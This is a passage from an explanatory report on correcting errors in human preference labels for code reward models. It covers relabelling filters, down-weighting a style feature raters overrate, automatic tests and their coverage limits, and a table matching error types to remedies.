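The filter had discarded about 14 million pairs. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues reversed the labels that appeared to be wrong in this pool and added the corrected pairs to the training data, the average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. The score on the coding part of JudgeBench rose from 78.6% to 85.7%, but these figures imply a difference of only three pairs out of 42.

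The method still depends on the people who checked the first pairs. If they all missed unsafe database queries, the automatic filter would discard or reverse the labels of raters who had noticed the problem.

### Training that allows for bad labels

Developers can also keep the labels as they are and change how much the reward model learns from each one. The corrections for flipped labels described earlier, including the item-by-item one in *When Human Preferences Flip*, treat errors as accidental, so they are not well suited to correcting a preference that raters share. Cho and colleagues' results on length bias are consistent with this.

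If developers know which feature raters overrate, they can give less weight to labels in which that feature won. Take the earlier dataset in which the correct program gets 46% of labels when it is plain and 94% when it is tidy. Count each label for a tidy program as *v* of a label. The correct program's share becomes

0.46 / (0.46 + 0.54v) when it is plain

0.94v / (0.94v + 0.06) when it is tidy

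With *v* at 0.5, the shares are 63% and 89%, so the reward model ranks the correct program higher in both cases. With *v* at about 0.23, both shares are close to 78%, and the preference for tidiness disappears. Any *v* between about 0.07 and 0.85 gives the right ranking, so the estimate of *v* doesn't have to be precise.

A related approach estimates how much a feature adds to the score and then subtracts it. Findeis and colleagues mention a version of AlpacaEval, a widely used judge, that does this for answer length. Subtraction and down-weighting both require data in which the feature varies separately from quality. If every tidy program in the dataset has a bug, researchers can't determine from the data whether raters liked the tidiness or failed to see the bug.

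To choose *v*, developers also need some pairs with known answers, because they can't tell from the labels alone whether raters chose tidy programs because they were better. They could use programs with planted bugs or thorough tests. They must also decide whether to remove the preference for tidy code entirely. Many programmers have good reasons for it, and a reward model that ignores tidiness would no longer favor the tidier of two working programs.

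### Automatic tests in place of raters

Tests can label individual programs without human judgement. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so neither fatigue nor the program's comments affect the label. For a request with a precise answer, like finding the median, a good set of tests is usually cheaper and more accurate than raters.

Tests settle only the cases they contain. If a bug affects a fraction *q* of inputs, *n* tests on randomly chosen inputs have this chance of exposing it:

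1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For a bug that affects one input in a hundred, three tests expose it 3% of the time, 34 tests 29% and 105 tests 65%. A bug that needs a particular malicious input will almost never turn up by chance, so somebody has to think of that input. A test author who has never heard of SQL injection won't think of an input that exploits it.

Written tests can also reject correct programs. Suppose a user requests an error message for invalid columns, and a hidden test requires the exact words "unknown column". Program B from the online shop example would fail because its message says "cannot sort by". A policy trained on that test would get no reward for writing a good check unless its wording happened to match.

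In Zhang's experiment, the original tests accepted wrong programs, and the larger set contained faulty tests that rejected other programs. Trębacz and colleagues also say that using their reviewer inside OpenAI exposed inconsistencies in evaluation datasets that the company had trusted, though they don't say how many.

Wen and colleagues' comparison of the two-test reward with the full APPS tests suggests that better tests reduce the harm. But even perfect tests of behaviour would give a readable function and an unreadable one the same reward.

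Developers can run tests on programs before raters compare them. Suppose 60% of a policy's programs are correct, and tests reject 80% of the wrong ones without rejecting any correct ones. About 88% of the remaining programs are then correct. In random pairs, the share with one correct program and one wrong program falls from 48% to 21%. Raters who can't tell which program works will therefore mislabel fewer pairs, and they will spend most of their time on questions where their opinion is useful, such as clarity. The remaining wrong programs will be harder to spot than average, so raters will probably make errors on a larger share of the mixed pairs than they did without the tests.

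The table matches each kind of error to the remedy most likely to correct it.

| Error in the labels | Remedy | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | More labels, or a correction for the error rate | Strong in theory and in experiments with flipped labels, mostly outside code |
| Failures that appear when code runs | Show the results to the rater or judge | Good for judge models; no controlled comparison for human votes |
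| Bugs that careful readers overlook | A critique model that gives checkable evidence | Good for finding bugs; untested for the coding model that results |
| Problems that need special knowledge | Specialists chosen by the bugs they catch | Moderate: studies show the gaps in knowledge, but not the effect of specialists' labels on reward models |
| A shared preference for style | Careful relabelling with tools, or less weight on the favoured feature | Moderate for relabelling across subjects; weak for down-weighting on code |
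| Real differences in taste | More than ten raters on selected pairs | Moderate, from simulations on other subjects |
| Wrong results on known inputs | Automatic tests | Strong for the inputs tested; none for the rest |
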